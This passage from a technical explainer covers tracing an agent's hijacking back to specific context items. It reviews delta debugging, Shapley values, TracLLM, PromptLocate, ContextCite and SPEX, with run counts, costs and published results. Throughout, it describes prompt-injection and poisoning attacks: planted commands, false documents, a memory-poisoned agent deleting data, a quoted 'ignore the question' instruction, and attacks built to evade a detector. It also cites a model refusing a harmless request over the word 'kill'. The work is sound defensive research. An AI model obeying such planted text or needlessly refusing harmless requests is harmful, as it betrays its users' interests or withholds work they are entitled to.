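| 10–13 | 1; 2; 7; 8 | No | Leave out one item at a time |
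| 14 | 2, 7, 8 | No | Put 1 back |
| 15 | 1, 7, 8 | Yes | Drop 2 |
| 16 | 1, 8 | Yes | Drop 7 and stop |

Ordinary halving fails on the first two runs. ddmin recovers because it also removes a small part and tests the larger set that remains, which can contain both culprits.

If a pool doesn't produce the behaviour, it is often reasonable to assume that no smaller pool inside it will. This assumption makes runs 3 to 6 and 10 to 13 unnecessary, which cuts the search from 16 runs to eight. For the full incident, with the email first and the form last among 1,024 items, ddmin takes 65 runs and about 1.6 million input tokens without this shortcut, and 29 runs and 1.1 million tokens with it. Repeated halving by removal would need at most 22 runs, but it works only if the investigator already knows that the culprits must be present together to produce the behaviour.

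### What ddmin guarantees

With reliable tests, the resulting set is *1-minimal*, meaning that it produces the behaviour but dropping any single item stops it. It is not necessarily the smallest such set. Cleve and Zeller (2000) point out in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing* that confirming a set is the smallest by testing alone can require testing every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra item.

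A 1-minimal set may contain irrelevant items. Suppose the context consists of the email, a tool call, the call's result and the form, in that order. A call without its result, or a result without its call, makes the input malformed, and the run fails. ddmin never tries to delete the two together, so it returns all four items although the email and the form are enough. *WDD* (2024) describes the same problem in programs, where a line that defines a variable has to stay until every line that uses the variable is deleted. This problem is another reason to treat a call and its result as one item.

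In the worst case, ddmin needs *n*² + 3*n* tests. It can run 4*n* tests splitting the set into smaller parts without success, then another *n*² − *n* if it can drop only one item per pass and that item is always the last one it tries. For 1,024 items, the total is 1,051,648 tests. The best case, a single culprit that works alone, takes at most 2 log₂ *n* tests, or 20 for 1,024 items. Cleve and Zeller note that skipping any pool contained in one that already tested negative makes the worst case proportional to *n*, if every test has a clear result.

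ddmin handles threshold causes poorly. In one of Zeller's examples, a program called FLEX crashed on any sequence of 2,121 or more characters of a certain kind. ddmin cut a million-character input to 2,122 characters in 494 tests, then took more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. For the shop, ddmin would return 40 of the 60 bad replies, and another order could produce a different 40. Deleting those 40 would stop the behaviour, since only 20 would remain, but deleting 21 would be enough.

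Tao and Xue list three assumptions behind the method:

- *Monotonicity*: adding items to a set that produces the behaviour never stops it. An email that warns the agent against a planted command breaks this assumption.
- *Unambiguity*: if two sets both produce the behaviour, so do the items they have in common. Redundant culprits break it.
- *Consistency*: every test has a definite result. Random model outputs break it.

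When several sets of documents can each cause the behaviour, ddmin returns only one of them. In Zeller's study, a web page that crashed the Mozilla browser contained several drop-down menus, and ddmin reported only one. The investigator can delete the reported set and search again, but this may miss part of a mixed cause. In the example with two copies of the form, ddmin reports the email and one copy. Deleting the email and that copy stops the behaviour, so a second search has no behaviour to trace and the other copy stays in the context. Deleting only the reported copy and rerunning would reveal the other one.

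ddmin tolerates random misses better than halving does. It drops items only after the behaviour has appeared without them, so if false alarms never occur, it cannot lose a needed item. A miss can only make the final set larger than necessary. The protection still has a price. At a 30% behaviour rate, with up to 13 runs per test, the 65 tests become about 670 runs. With the shortcut, the 29 tests become about 200 runs, but a miss can then mislead the search more seriously because it also rules out every smaller pool.

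Tao and Xue make the shortcut less risky by tracking how often earlier results have supported monotonicity. Their method is more likely to skip a test when that support is greater. On ordinary programs, it took 59.2% less processing time than CHISEL, an established tool. Another variant, ProbDD, estimates the probability that each item is needed and tries to delete the least likely ones together. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging* (2024) that ProbDD is faster than ddmin but does not guarantee a 1-minimal result.

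Deleting items can also change which failure the test detects. Zeller's shortened input for FLEX had 2,121 characters when any crash counted, but 6,749 when the crash had to occur at the same point in the program as the original crash. In the incident, the test should therefore check for the same supplier and the same new account number, not just any attempt to edit an account.

### Delta debugging on prompts

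Researchers have recently begun applying ddmin to language models, mostly to short prompts. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) used it on worked examples that teach a model to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They accepted a deletion only if the model still produced the original formulas for two fixed inquiries and did so again on a repeat run. If the repeat differed, they treated the result as unresolved and kept the text.

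Across six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, each at two temperatures, ddmin removed an average of 65.3% of the examples' 1,749 characters, with a standard deviation of 15.8 percentage points. The share ranged from 38.4% for Mistral-Small-24B to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. One repeat run is a weak check of a shortened example, because in ten further runs at temperature 0, four of the six models reproduced the original formulas every time, and at temperature 0.5 only three did.

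The minimal text also depended on the model. At temperature 0, Alfageeh and colleagues gave each model's shortened examples to the other five, and 8 of the 30 combinations produced no usable output. An investigator should search with the model that misbehaved, because a cheaper substitute may need different text. The study covers only one task and one short prompt, so its percentages do not predict how much of a 200,000-token context an agent's misbehaviour depends on.

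*DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to searching for the text responsible. It uses delta debugging to find the smallest phrase that makes a model refuse a harmless request. In one example, a model refused to explain how to kill a background Python process, and the search isolated the word "kill". When the researchers replaced it with "terminate", the model answered. Repairs like this reduced unnecessary refusals by an average of 69.19% on existing test sets.

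*SkillReducer* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) shortens the descriptions that an agent uses to choose among packaged instructions. It searches for a shorter description using a simulation of the agent's choice, which takes about two seconds per test. It then tries the result on the real agent and restores deleted clauses if the description no longer works. When agent runs are slow, someone investigating an incident could similarly use a simplified test for most of the search and confirm the result on the full agent.

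### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

Another approach gives every item a share of the responsibility. The *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory, imagines the items joining an empty context one at a time and credits each with the change it causes on arrival. An item's value is its average credit over all possible orders. In the notation used for ablations,

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *b*(*S* with *i*) − *b*(*S*) ],

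where the sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and |*S*| is the number of items in *S*. The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the items of *S* arrive before *i*.

If the email and the form are the only items, there are only two orders. The table shows which item gets the credit, assuming the behaviour never appears without them.

| Order of arrival | All-of cause | Any-of cause |
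|---|---|---|
| Email, then form | Form | Email |
| Form, then email | Email | Form |
| Shapley values | ½ each | ½ each |

The second item to arrive gets the credit in the all-of case because it completes the cause, while the first gets it in the any-of case because it is already enough. Each item's average credit is the same in both cases, although deleting one item stops the behaviour only in the all-of case. In a larger group of *m* interchangeable culprits, each gets 1/*m* whether the behaviour needs one of them, all of them or some number in between. The shop's 60 replies get 1.7% each, so the threshold of 40 can't be seen from the scores.

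An interaction score distinguishes the two kinds of cause. For two items, the score is *b*(both) − *b*(email) − *b*(form) + *b*(neither), which is +1 for the all-of cause (both items are needed) and −1 for the any-of cause (either is enough). A method called SPEX estimates such scores for long inputs.

Shapley values give zero to an item that never changes the result and equal shares to interchangeable items, and all the shares add up to the difference between the full context and an empty one. They are therefore good at separating items that matter, including redundant culprits that single deletions miss, from items that don't. They can also identify the best item to remove. For example, if the behaviour needs the email and either of two copies of the form, there are six possible orders for adding the three items. The email completes the cause in four of them and each copy in one. The email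 therefore gets ⅔ and each copy ⅙, and deleting the email stops the behaviour.

In a large group, the average can hide an important item because the item gets no credit in most orders. Wang and colleagues therefore average only the largest contributions, for example the top 20%. For the two-item causes, this raises every score from ½ to 1. The culprits are then easier to spot, but the scores still don't distinguish the all-of case from the any-of case.

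Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a result for every subset of items, so Wang and colleagues describe the usual approximation, which is to sample random orders. For the incident, adding the 1,024 items one at a time in a single order takes 107 million input tokens, or $214 at the earlier price. If the behaviour is reliable and never disappears as items are added, repeated halving finds the decisive item in ten runs, using somewhat over a million tokens. An item's Shapley value is then the share of random orders in which this search finds it.

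The names that come up across five random orders also help show how many documents are responsible. If two are equally responsible, the five runs will name both 15 times out of 16. If 60 are equally responsible, there is an 84% chance that all five names will be different, so five different names suggest that no small set of documents is to blame. If only two names keep coming up, one more run with just one of those items takes 2,200 tokens and shows whether it is enough alone or needs the other.

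## How well do grouped searches work on real models?

The test counts given so far are calculations, and most assume that the culprits form a pure any-of or all-of cause. Two methods published in 2025, TracLLM and PromptLocate, apply grouped searches to real models. TracLLM reruns the model on groups of passages and keeps the groups that matter most. PromptLocate checks groups with a trained detector instead of rerunning the hijacked model. In both cases the researchers planted the malicious text, so they knew what each search should find.

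### How TracLLM narrows the search

TracLLM resembles halving, except that it follows several groups at once. The investigator first chooses *K*, the number of items to report, which Wang and colleagues normally set to five. The search then has four steps:

1. Split the context in half, split each half again, and continue until there are more than *K* groups. With *K* = 5, this gives eight groups.
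2. Score each group by how much it contributes to the output.
3. Keep the *K* groups with the highest scores and discard the others.
4. Split each remaining group in half and return to step 2. Stop when all *K* groups are single items.

In the supplier incident, the first round scores eight groups of 128 items. The second scores ten groups of 64, the third ten groups of 32, and so on until the eighth scores ten single items. The search therefore needs 78 scores, compared with 1,024 for scoring every item. With *K* = 1, it would be ordinary halving that tests both halves. Keeping five groups lets the search follow several culprits, and a culprit's group can stay in the search even when another group scores higher.

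TracLLM can use any scoring method. The simplest is to run each group by itself, as single text contribution does with individual items. For the incident, this takes 78 runs and 614,800 input tokens, about a quarter of the tokens needed to test every item alone. With the instruction cached, however, the grouped search processes more new tokens than single-item testing (460,800 versus 206,800), because the groups cover the same text more than once.

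Scoring groups by their Shapley values takes many more runs, but it can find items that cause the hijacking only in combination. With 20 random orders of the groups, searching the incident's context takes 1,560 runs and about 49 million tokens, or $99 at the earlier price. Applying 20 orders directly to the 1,024 items would take 20,480 runs and 2.1 billion tokens, or about $4,280. For *e* orders and *n* items, the number of runs grows with *Ke* log *n* instead of *en*, and the number of tokens grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n*².

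### Using only the highest scores

The top-20% average described earlier counts only the best four of 20 orders towards a group's score. In one test with five false documents, this raised precision and recall from 0.78 to as much as 0.90. *Precision* is the share of reported items that are malicious, and *recall* is the share of malicious items that are reported. The gain was slight on MuSiQue, a set of questions about long documents. Wang and colleagues chose 20% over 5% to make the results more stable.

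The rule suits their experiments on open models, where scores come from probabilities and so vary little at random. It is riskier when each run produces one sampled output. Suppose the culprit works in 30% of runs. An innocent group will then appear to trigger the behaviour in about two of 20 orders, because the previous run happened not to show it. Its best four scores would average about 0.5, compared with nearly 1 for the culprit's group. An ordinary average is probably safer here, since chance increases and decreases cancel out.

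TracLLM also runs the search separately with three scoring methods (single text contribution, leave-one-out and Shapley values) and gives each item the highest of its three scores. Items outside a method's top *K* get zero from that method, and leave-one-out scores count double because they tend to be smaller. Wang and colleagues tested the combination with one, three and five injected instructions, including some split across two passages. No single method was best in every setting, but the combination matched or beat whichever was best.

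### What the guarantee covers

Wang and colleagues prove that TracLLM with Shapley values will report every culprit if the cause is purely any-of or all-of, the tests are reliable, and *K* is at least the number of culprits. Adding a group without culprits never changes the result, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a culprit has a positive value because adding it changes the result in at least one order. This happens when the group is added first for an any-of cause, or last for an all-of cause. At most *K* groups can contain culprits, so the search never discards a group that contains one.

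The proof assumes exact Shapley values, which average over every possible order. Sampling 20 orders leaves a small risk of missing a culprit. If five any-of culprits are in five different groups, each group has a 1.2% chance of scoring zero because it never comes first among the five.

Mixed causes are a more serious problem. Suppose that, in the earlier example of an email and two copies of a form, the email and the first copy are in the same group. That group produces the behaviour by itself. The second copy is in another group and never makes a difference, so its Shapley value is zero and the search may discard it. As with ddmin, the investigator would then find the email and the first copy but miss the second.

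The proof also doesn't cover threshold causes, or emails that warn the agent against a planted command, since adding such an email can stop the behaviour.

### The main comparison

For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They took 100 long documents from each of three question-answering and summarising datasets and inserted the instruction "When the query is [query], output [incorrect answer]" at five random places in each document. They cut the documents into 100-word passages and had every method report five of them. Documents from MuSiQue, one of the datasets, average 11,214 words, or about 112 passages.

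A second set of experiments used false documents instead of instructions. For each question, an attack called PoisonedRAG generated five texts supporting a wrong answer, and the software retrieved 50 documents from a database of millions. The experiments used three datasets, including HotpotQA.

The table also includes ContextCite, which fits a simple weighted sum to the results of random ablations.

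| Method | MuSiQue precision | MuSiQue recall | Seconds | HotpotQA precision and recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 404 | 0.80 | 135 |
| Single text contribution | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley values, 20 orders | 0.95 | 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.78 | 282 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 0.72 | 0.60 | 411 | 0.74 | 170 |
| Shapley values, 5 orders (10 on HotpotQA) | 0.68 | 0.55 | 456 | 0.75 | 146 |
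| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192 | 0.27 | 27 |

On MuSiQue, single text contribution matched TracLLM's accuracy in about 1% of the time. Each of the five injected instructions works alone, which is the any-of case that single text contribution handles best. It makes about 112 runs of one passage each, which together contain roughly as much text as the original document. Calculations from the algorithm suggest that TracLLM's Shapley search makes around 960 runs on the same document, which together contain about 200 times the document's text.

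Leave-one-out also makes about 112 runs, but each run contains nearly the whole document, and the method took 46 times as long as single text contribution. Its low accuracy is expected when any one of several passages is enough to cause the output, because removing one leaves the others in place.

TracLLM's advantage over the other methods that test combinations is clearer. Ordinary Shapley values needed 20 orders and nearly five times as long to match TracLLM on MuSiQue. The time difference grows with context length. Wang and colleagues estimated from a single example that ordinary Shapley values take 18 times as long as TracLLM on a context of 40,000 words.

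### Why reporting five passages limits the scores

TracLLM's recall of 0.77 means that it missed almost a quarter of the malicious passages, mostly because it could report only five. A passage counts as malicious if it contains any part of an injected instruction, and some instructions cross the boundary between two passages, which makes both count. A precision of 0.94 means that about 4.7 of the five reported passages were malicious. If those were 77% of the total, there were about 6.1 malicious passages per document, so no method that reports five could exceed a recall of about 0.82.

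With a single injection, the five-passage limit reduces precision instead. If only one passage is malicious, at least four of the five reported passages are not, so precision cannot exceed 0.20. TracLLM scored 0.24, which was possible only because some injected instructions spanned two passages. Low precision in these experiments is therefore weak evidence of a poor search.

If a search reports five items and four are false positives, an investigator can easily rule those four out by testing every combination of the five. There are 32 combinations, including none and all five. In the incident, testing them all would take 80,000 input tokens and cost $0.16. If the tests are reliable, the results would show which of the five items matter and whether each works alone or needs another.

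Another test of the search is whether deleting the passages it reports stops the attack. With three injected instructions, deletion cut the attack's success rate from 96% to 2% on the NarrativeQA stories and from 88% to 0% on the QMSum meeting transcripts. With three false documents per question, the rate fell from 68% to 19% on HotpotQA. The model gave the attack's wrong answer 17% of the time there even without an attack, so deletion removed most of the attack's effect.

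### When grouping is worth the extra runs

TracLLM did better than testing each passage on its own when the attacker planted only one instruction. The next table gives recall averaged over the three datasets in each set of experiments.

| Malicious texts planted | Instructions: single text contribution | Instructions: TracLLM | False documents: single text contribution | False documents: TracLLM |
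|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

Wang and colleagues suspect that TracLLM benefits from testing each text in combination with others. For instructions, the passage boundaries probably explain part of the gap. An instruction split across two passages may need both halves to work, and single text contribution never tests them together. With one injection, TracLLM found an average of 1.2 malicious passages per document and single text contribution found 1.0, as we would expect if it often found only half of a split instruction. Splitting can't explain the gap for false documents, which stayed whole.

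TracLLM's advantage over single text contribution is much larger when two texts have to act together. Wang and colleagues planted one passage stating that Bob's favourite phrase is "No idea." and another telling the model to ignore the question and output Bob's favourite phrase. The pair succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 65% of cases. TracLLM had a recall of 0.95, compared with 0.14 for single text contribution.

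In a version with false information, one text attributed the wrong answer to an entertainment magazine and the other told the model to trust the magazine. Recall was 0.91 for TracLLM and 0.36 for single text contribution. GPT-4o-mini did not provide the probabilities, so both methods compared the wording of its outputs. TracLLM still found nearly all the planted texts. When Wang and colleagues repeated the joint-instruction experiment for the AttnTrace paper, TracLLM took 388.5 seconds per case.

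These results show that testing combinations matters for joint causes, but not that TracLLM is the most efficient way to test them. The joint-text comparison doesn't include leave-one-out, which in theory should find both members of an all-of pair. It also omits repeated halving by removal, which would need at most 22 reliable runs to find a pair among 1,024 items. An investigator who already knows that the cause is all-of might not need Shapley values.

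### More culprits than the search can report

There may be more than *K* culprits. Wang and colleagues handle this by deleting the five reported passages and running the model again. If the output stays the same, they repeat the search on the remaining text. With ten injected instructions on MuSiQue, this took 2.11 searches on average. Precision was 0.93, recall was 0.80, and the attack's success rate fell from 79% to 1%.

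The repeated searches also suit some threshold causes. In the shop with 60 bad replies and a threshold of 40, the assistant follows the policy again after 21 deletions. If each search found five bad replies, the searches would end after the fifth, with 25 deleted. The proof does not cover threshold causes, so this outcome is not guaranteed. In the incident, the check after each deletion would also need several runs, since one clean result may be luck.

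### How far these results carry over

TracLLM gave similar results on five other models, with precision between 0.60 and 0.66 and recall between 0.82 and 0.90 for three injected instructions. It also worked on a medical-records agent that used 50 past experiences from its memory as examples. An attacker had planted three malicious experiences that made the agent delete data when a trigger phrase appeared. TracLLM found at least 98% of the malicious experiences, and deleting the five it flagged reduced the attack's success rate from 74–93% to at most 7%. This test resembles the supplier incident more than question answering does, because the harm came from an action.

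Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on ordinary text, using 303 comments from the Reddit discussion behind Google's advice to put glue in pizza sauce. When asked for the one comment most responsible for the answer, TracLLM returned the joke comment that suggested glue. This shows that TracLLM can find a harmless-looking source, but the test does not directly reconstruct Google's error because it used Llama-3.1-8B rather than Google's model.

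The main experiments used documents of roughly 10,000 to 18,000 words, while the incident's context holds about 150,000. Most of the models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Newer models can still be vulnerable, though. Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of instruction worked on GPT-5 in 60% of cases.

### Searching with a detector

*PromptLocate* replaces the behaviour test with a detector of injected instructions. The detector is a language model told to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows it. If that text contains an instruction that diverts the model, the key will be missing from its output. The method starts with DataSentinel, a version of Mistral-7B trained for this task, and trains it further to recognise parts of instructions.

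The software cuts the text into segments wherever the embeddings of two neighbouring words differ enough in meaning. It then uses binary search to find the shortest opening stretch that the detector flags. The last segment of that stretch completes a recognisable instruction, so the software marks it as contaminated and sets it aside. It repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the remaining text.

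Besides an instruction, an attack often includes data, such as two sentences for the model to choose between. The detector tends to miss this data because it contains no command, so PromptLocate also examines the segments after each injected instruction. It marks those that lower the probability that GPT-2, a small older language model, assigns to the text after them.

Testing growing groups of segments helps because a single segment may contain too little of an instruction for the detector to recognise. After the extra training, the detector still missed 63% of contaminated segments when it tested them one at a time. On a standard benchmark, though, the full method did almost as well with single segments (0.96 word overlap with the true injected text) as with groups (0.97).

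Grouped search helped more when an attacker split one instruction across three product reviews. Checking reviews separately missed 32% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 44% of the clean ones. Grouped search missed 2% and wrongly flagged 1%.

On the benchmark, PromptLocate's word-level precision was at least 0.98 and its word-level recall at least 0.95 across seven known attacks. On AgentDojo, which simulates agents using tools, recall ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. Recall was lowest on tasks in the messaging app Slack, but deleting the text PromptLocate reported still reduced the attack's score there from 0.92 to 0.05. In one example, PromptLocate removed a command but left the introduction before it and the signature after it.

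*PromptLocate* also describes eight attacks designed to evade it. Four interfere with the segmentation, for example by adding full stops or removing punctuation. Two optimise the wording to evade the detector, and two rearrange the injected data or mix it with clean text. Word overlap stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. However, these tests assume the text is already known to be contaminated, and an attack that evades the first detection would never trigger the search.

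The paper reports much lower overlap for methods that score segments by their effect on the output than for PromptLocate. In one attack, picking the highest-scoring segment gave an overlap of 0.42 with single-segment tests and 0.44 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.97 for PromptLocate. However, the benchmark rewards finding all the injected text, including parts that had little effect on the output, and it includes cases where the model did not carry out the injected task. PromptLocate's higher score therefore does not show that it is better at finding causes.

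### False facts and long pages

PromptLocate cannot be expected to find a false statement that contains no instruction. Wang and colleagues write in the AttnTrace paper that the method "would be ineffective for knowledge corruption attacks by design". *PromptLocate* acknowledges the problem and gives an example in which an attacker adds a complaint about the plot to a favourable book review. The complaint can change a model's verdict from positive to negative, but it reads like any other opinion.

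In the incident, the detector would probably flag the command in white type even if the command had no effect on the agent. It would probably not flag the supplier's genuine notice about its new bank or the demonstrations in which staff update accounts without asking, although either could be the cause. PromptLocate only inspects the text, so an investigator still has to delete what it finds and rerun the agent to check whether that text was the cause.

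PromptLocate also struggles with long texts. It took about 10 seconds on a 76-word sample and 22 seconds on a 356-word one, which is efficient, but an agent's context is far longer. On the MuSiQue documents, Wang and colleagues found that it reported an average of 1,173 tokens, of which 1,093 were clean. They suspect this happened because the detector wasn't trained on long texts, and DataSentinel flagged every clean long context in their tests. If a detector flags any text above a certain length, PromptLocate's search for the shortest flagged stretch will find the length at which false alarms begin, regardless of where the real instruction is.

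In *WebSentinel*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar problems on web pages. They divided the number of segments in both the reported and true sets by the number in either set, and PromptLocate averaged 0.173 on this measure over attacked and clean pages. DataSentinel flagged at least 95% of the clean pages in four of the five collections. Some attacks, such as a duplicate form that collects personal data, contained no explicit instruction.

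WebSentinel, the paper's own method, averaged 0.987. It extracts elements such as forms, pop-ups, comments and emails, then asks GPT-4o whether each one fits the rest of the page. WebSentinel missed 1% of the pages with planted forms or duplicate elements when it had the surrounding page as context, and about half of them when it didn't.

Wang and colleagues chose the eight element types to match five known attacks, and the test pages came from those same attacks, so the score may be lower for attacks that use other parts of a page. An agent's context also contains material that fits none of the eight types, such as contract passages and demonstrations.

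## Can every document be scored from a limited number of ablations?

A grouped search discards items as it goes, so one misleading result can permanently rule out the item responsible. The alternative is to keep every item as a candidate, run the model on many different subsets of the context, and use all the results to calculate an *attribution score* for each item. This score estimates how much the item contributed to the output.

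### Random halves and a weighted sum

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, proposed the best-known method of this type. It has three steps:

1. Flip a coin for each item to decide whether to keep it, so that each run contains about half of the context.
2. Read the probability *p* that the model gives to the original output, and convert it to *log-odds*, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).
3. Find the weighted sum of the items present that best predicts the log-odds. Each item's weight is its score.

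A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and log-odds have no upper or lower limit. This makes them suitable for a weighted sum, whereas adding up effects on a probability could give a result above 1.

The third step uses LASSO, which minimises the prediction error plus a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero.

Suppose there are six items, and each run keeps three. ContextCite would choose the three at random, but a fixed arrangement makes the arithmetic easier. A control run with no items gives the starting level.

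| Run | Items kept | Probability of the unwanted tool call | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | none | 1.8% | −4 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 4.7% | −3 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5 | 88% | 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 6 | 1.8% | −4 |
| 4 | 3, 5, 6 | 95% | 3 |

A weight of 6 for item 5 and 1 for item 3, added to the starting level of −4, reproduces every row. Four runs cannot normally determine six weights, and other solutions exist. For example, weights of 1, −2, 2, 1, 4 and 1 for the six items fit just as well. But the sizes of those weights add up to 11, compared with 7 for the first solution, so LASSO prefers the first. (The penalty would also shrink its two weights slightly.)

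This is non-adaptive group testing with graded results. If the investigator recorded only whether the tool call was likely, runs 1 and 3 would rule out every item except item 5, and COMP would report only item 5. The graded results also show that item 3 makes a small contribution.

The number of ablations can be much lower than the number of items if few items matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues cite a theorem that, when a coin flip decides whether to keep each item, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to *k* log *n*, where *k* is the number of items with any effect and *n* is the total number of items. Group testing has a similar formula because the main difficulty in both problems is finding which few items matter.

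### What 64 ablations buy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested 32, 64, 128 and 256 ablations and found that 32 were enough to beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. In one example, 32 ablations of a 98-sentence context identified two sentences as the main sources of an answer about the weather in Antarctica.

In the supplier incident, 64 ablations would process about 6.7 million tokens, including the instruction repeated in each run, and cost $13 at the earlier price. That is about 30 times as many tokens as halving by inclusion and about a thirtieth as many as leave-one-out. All 64 ablations can run in parallel, and the same runs can score several parts of the output, which helps if the agent did more than one thing wrong.

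The evidence for such small numbers comes from short contexts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues' datasets averaged 32 to 166 sentences per context, and every context had to fit into 8,192 tokens. The incident's context is 25 times that limit.

An investigator can check the fit by setting aside a few ablations and comparing their predicted results with the real ones. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) made this comparison on three datasets and three models. The rank correlation between ContextCite's predictions and the real results was between 0.77 and 0.97, where 1 means the two orderings agree perfectly. For the incident, ten extra ablations would take about a million tokens.

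ContextCite can also locate planted commands. Cohen-Wang and colleagues summarise its success rate as over 95%, but their detailed results vary by attack:

| Attack | Model | Successful attacks tested | Planted text ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten commands | Phi-3-mini | 20 | 90% |
| Computer-optimised text that triggers a refusal | Phi-3-mini | 22 | 85% |
| Computer-optimised wrapper around a command | Llama-3-8B | 91 | 99% |

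ContextCite's misses may not all be real errors. One handwritten command only made the model mention the wrong variety of pool in an otherwise ordinary answer about a player, so most of the output came from other sentences. In another case, the model refused to summarise an article about a town in New York. ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire, and the model refused even without the planted text. The benchmark counted this as a failure, although ContextCite had probably found the real cause.

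### Where a weighted sum goes wrong

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear approximation to fail when many sources contain the same information. If there are five culprits and any one of them is enough to hijack the model, a random half of the sources omits all five in only about one run in 32. With 64 ablations, the fit would depend on about two runs for evidence of what the model does without a culprit. This may partly explain why ContextCite did worse than single text contribution in the TracLLM comparison, where every document contained five planted instructions.

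More ablations would make the scores more precise but not larger. If any one of *m* culprits is enough to produce the full effect, and that effect counts as 1, the best-fitting weight for each culprit is 1/2^(*m*−1), which is ½ for two culprits and 1/16 for five. The weights are exactly the same when all *m* culprits are required, so ContextCite, like the Shapley value, cannot distinguish a hijacking that required both the email and the form from one that either could have caused alone.

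Threshold causes violate the assumption that few items matter. Suppose the context contains the 44 bad demonstrations from the earlier invented curve. When about half of them are present, each extra one raises the log-odds by about 0.05. In a design of this kind, the penalty setting that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use subtracts about 0.04 from every weight. Each demonstration would therefore score below 0.01, no matter how many ablations the investigator ran.

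### Scoring combinations

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, score sets of items as well as single items. They write the model's response as a sum with one coefficient for every possible set. In any given run, a coefficient counts positively if the run keeps an even number of the set's items and negatively if it keeps an odd number. For the email and the form, with 1 for the behaviour and 0 for its absence, the coefficients are:

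| Set | All-of cause | Any-of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (the average over all runs) | ¼ | ¾ |
| Email | −¼ | −¼ |
| Form | −¼ | −¼ |
| Email and form | ¼ | −¼ |

As with the earlier interaction score, only the sign for the pair shows which kind of cause it is.

The incident has far too many pairs and trios to estimate their coefficients one by one. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that only a few coefficients are large and finds them with techniques engineers developed for sending messages over noisy lines. It tests subsets in batches of 256, chosen so that the results can be separated into 256 totals, each combining a different group of coefficients. With so few large coefficients, many totals contain only one.

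To find which set a large coefficient belongs to, SPEX repeats the batch after switching selected items from kept to deleted or the reverse. The coefficient changes sign if the switch affects an odd number of items in its set. The pattern of signs identifies the set, much as the results of ten fixed pools gave the binary number of a single culprit. SPEX takes the switches from an error-correcting code, so it can still identify the set if a few signs are wrong.

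Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. They report that it predicted the model's output on new subsets up to 20% more accurately than methods that score items separately. For one question with 128 sentences of context, the strongest trio SPEX found was the same three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

SPEX needs a very large number of runs. With Kang and colleagues' settings, it needs approximately 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ *n*, or 38,400 for the incident. Each run keeps about half of the context, so the runs total 4 billion tokens and cost about $8,000. SPEX can also fail if many combinations matter.

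*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses another regularity to reduce the number of runs. When a large set has a strong effect, its smaller subsets usually do too. In two tasks, over 80% of the subsets made by dropping one item from the strongest sets were also among the strongest. The all-of pair in the table has this property because the email and the form each have their own coefficient.

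ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets and fits *gradient-boosted trees* to the results. These are small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. A tree can split first on whether the email is present and then, only if it is, on whether the form is too, so it finds combinations that build up step by step. The software then extracts the strongest coefficients from the trees.

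On two tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Across four datasets, it predicted outputs about 15% to 25% better than a LASSO fit. Butler and colleagues also found that with limited runs, SPEX was often no better than LASSO, so SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs to have an advantage.

ProxySPEX is still too expensive to run on all 1,024 items in the incident. Butler and colleagues tested budgets of 2 to 8 times *n* log₂ *n* runs, where *n* is the number of items, so even the smallest budget would be 20,480 runs. If a grouped search had already narrowed the candidates to 32 items, the smallest budget would be 320 runs, which would use 1.7 million tokens and cost about $3.

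### Cheaper leave-one-out

Liu and colleagues built AttriBoT for the simpler task of estimating the effect of removing one item. Reusing cached prefixes roughly halves the computation, as the earlier calculation showed, and two other techniques reduce it by more.

The first option is to use a smaller model. The large model's output stays fixed, and the small model only calculates how likely that output is after each deletion. On HotpotQA questions, scores from an 8-billion-parameter model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family, and a 1-billion-parameter model reached 0.88. A safer version uses the small model to make a shortlist and the large model to score it. The 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring sentences included 85% of the sentences that scored unusually high with the large model.

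A second way to reduce the number of ablations is to delete whole groups before single items. Liu and colleagues found that the effect of deleting a paragraph was close to the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences separately, with a correlation of 0.97. An investigator can therefore delete each paragraph in turn, keep only the paragraphs with the largest effects, and test their sentences within that shorter context.

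For the incident, this could mean deleting 32 groups of 32 items in turn, selecting the two groups with the largest effects, and then testing the 64 items in them one at a time. That takes 96 runs and 7.3 million tokens, about 1/29 of the tokens needed for full leave-one-out.

| Procedure for the incident | Runs | Input tokens | Cost at $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving by inclusion, one culprit | 10 | 0.2 million | $0.45 |
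| ContextCite | 64 | 6.7 million | $13 |
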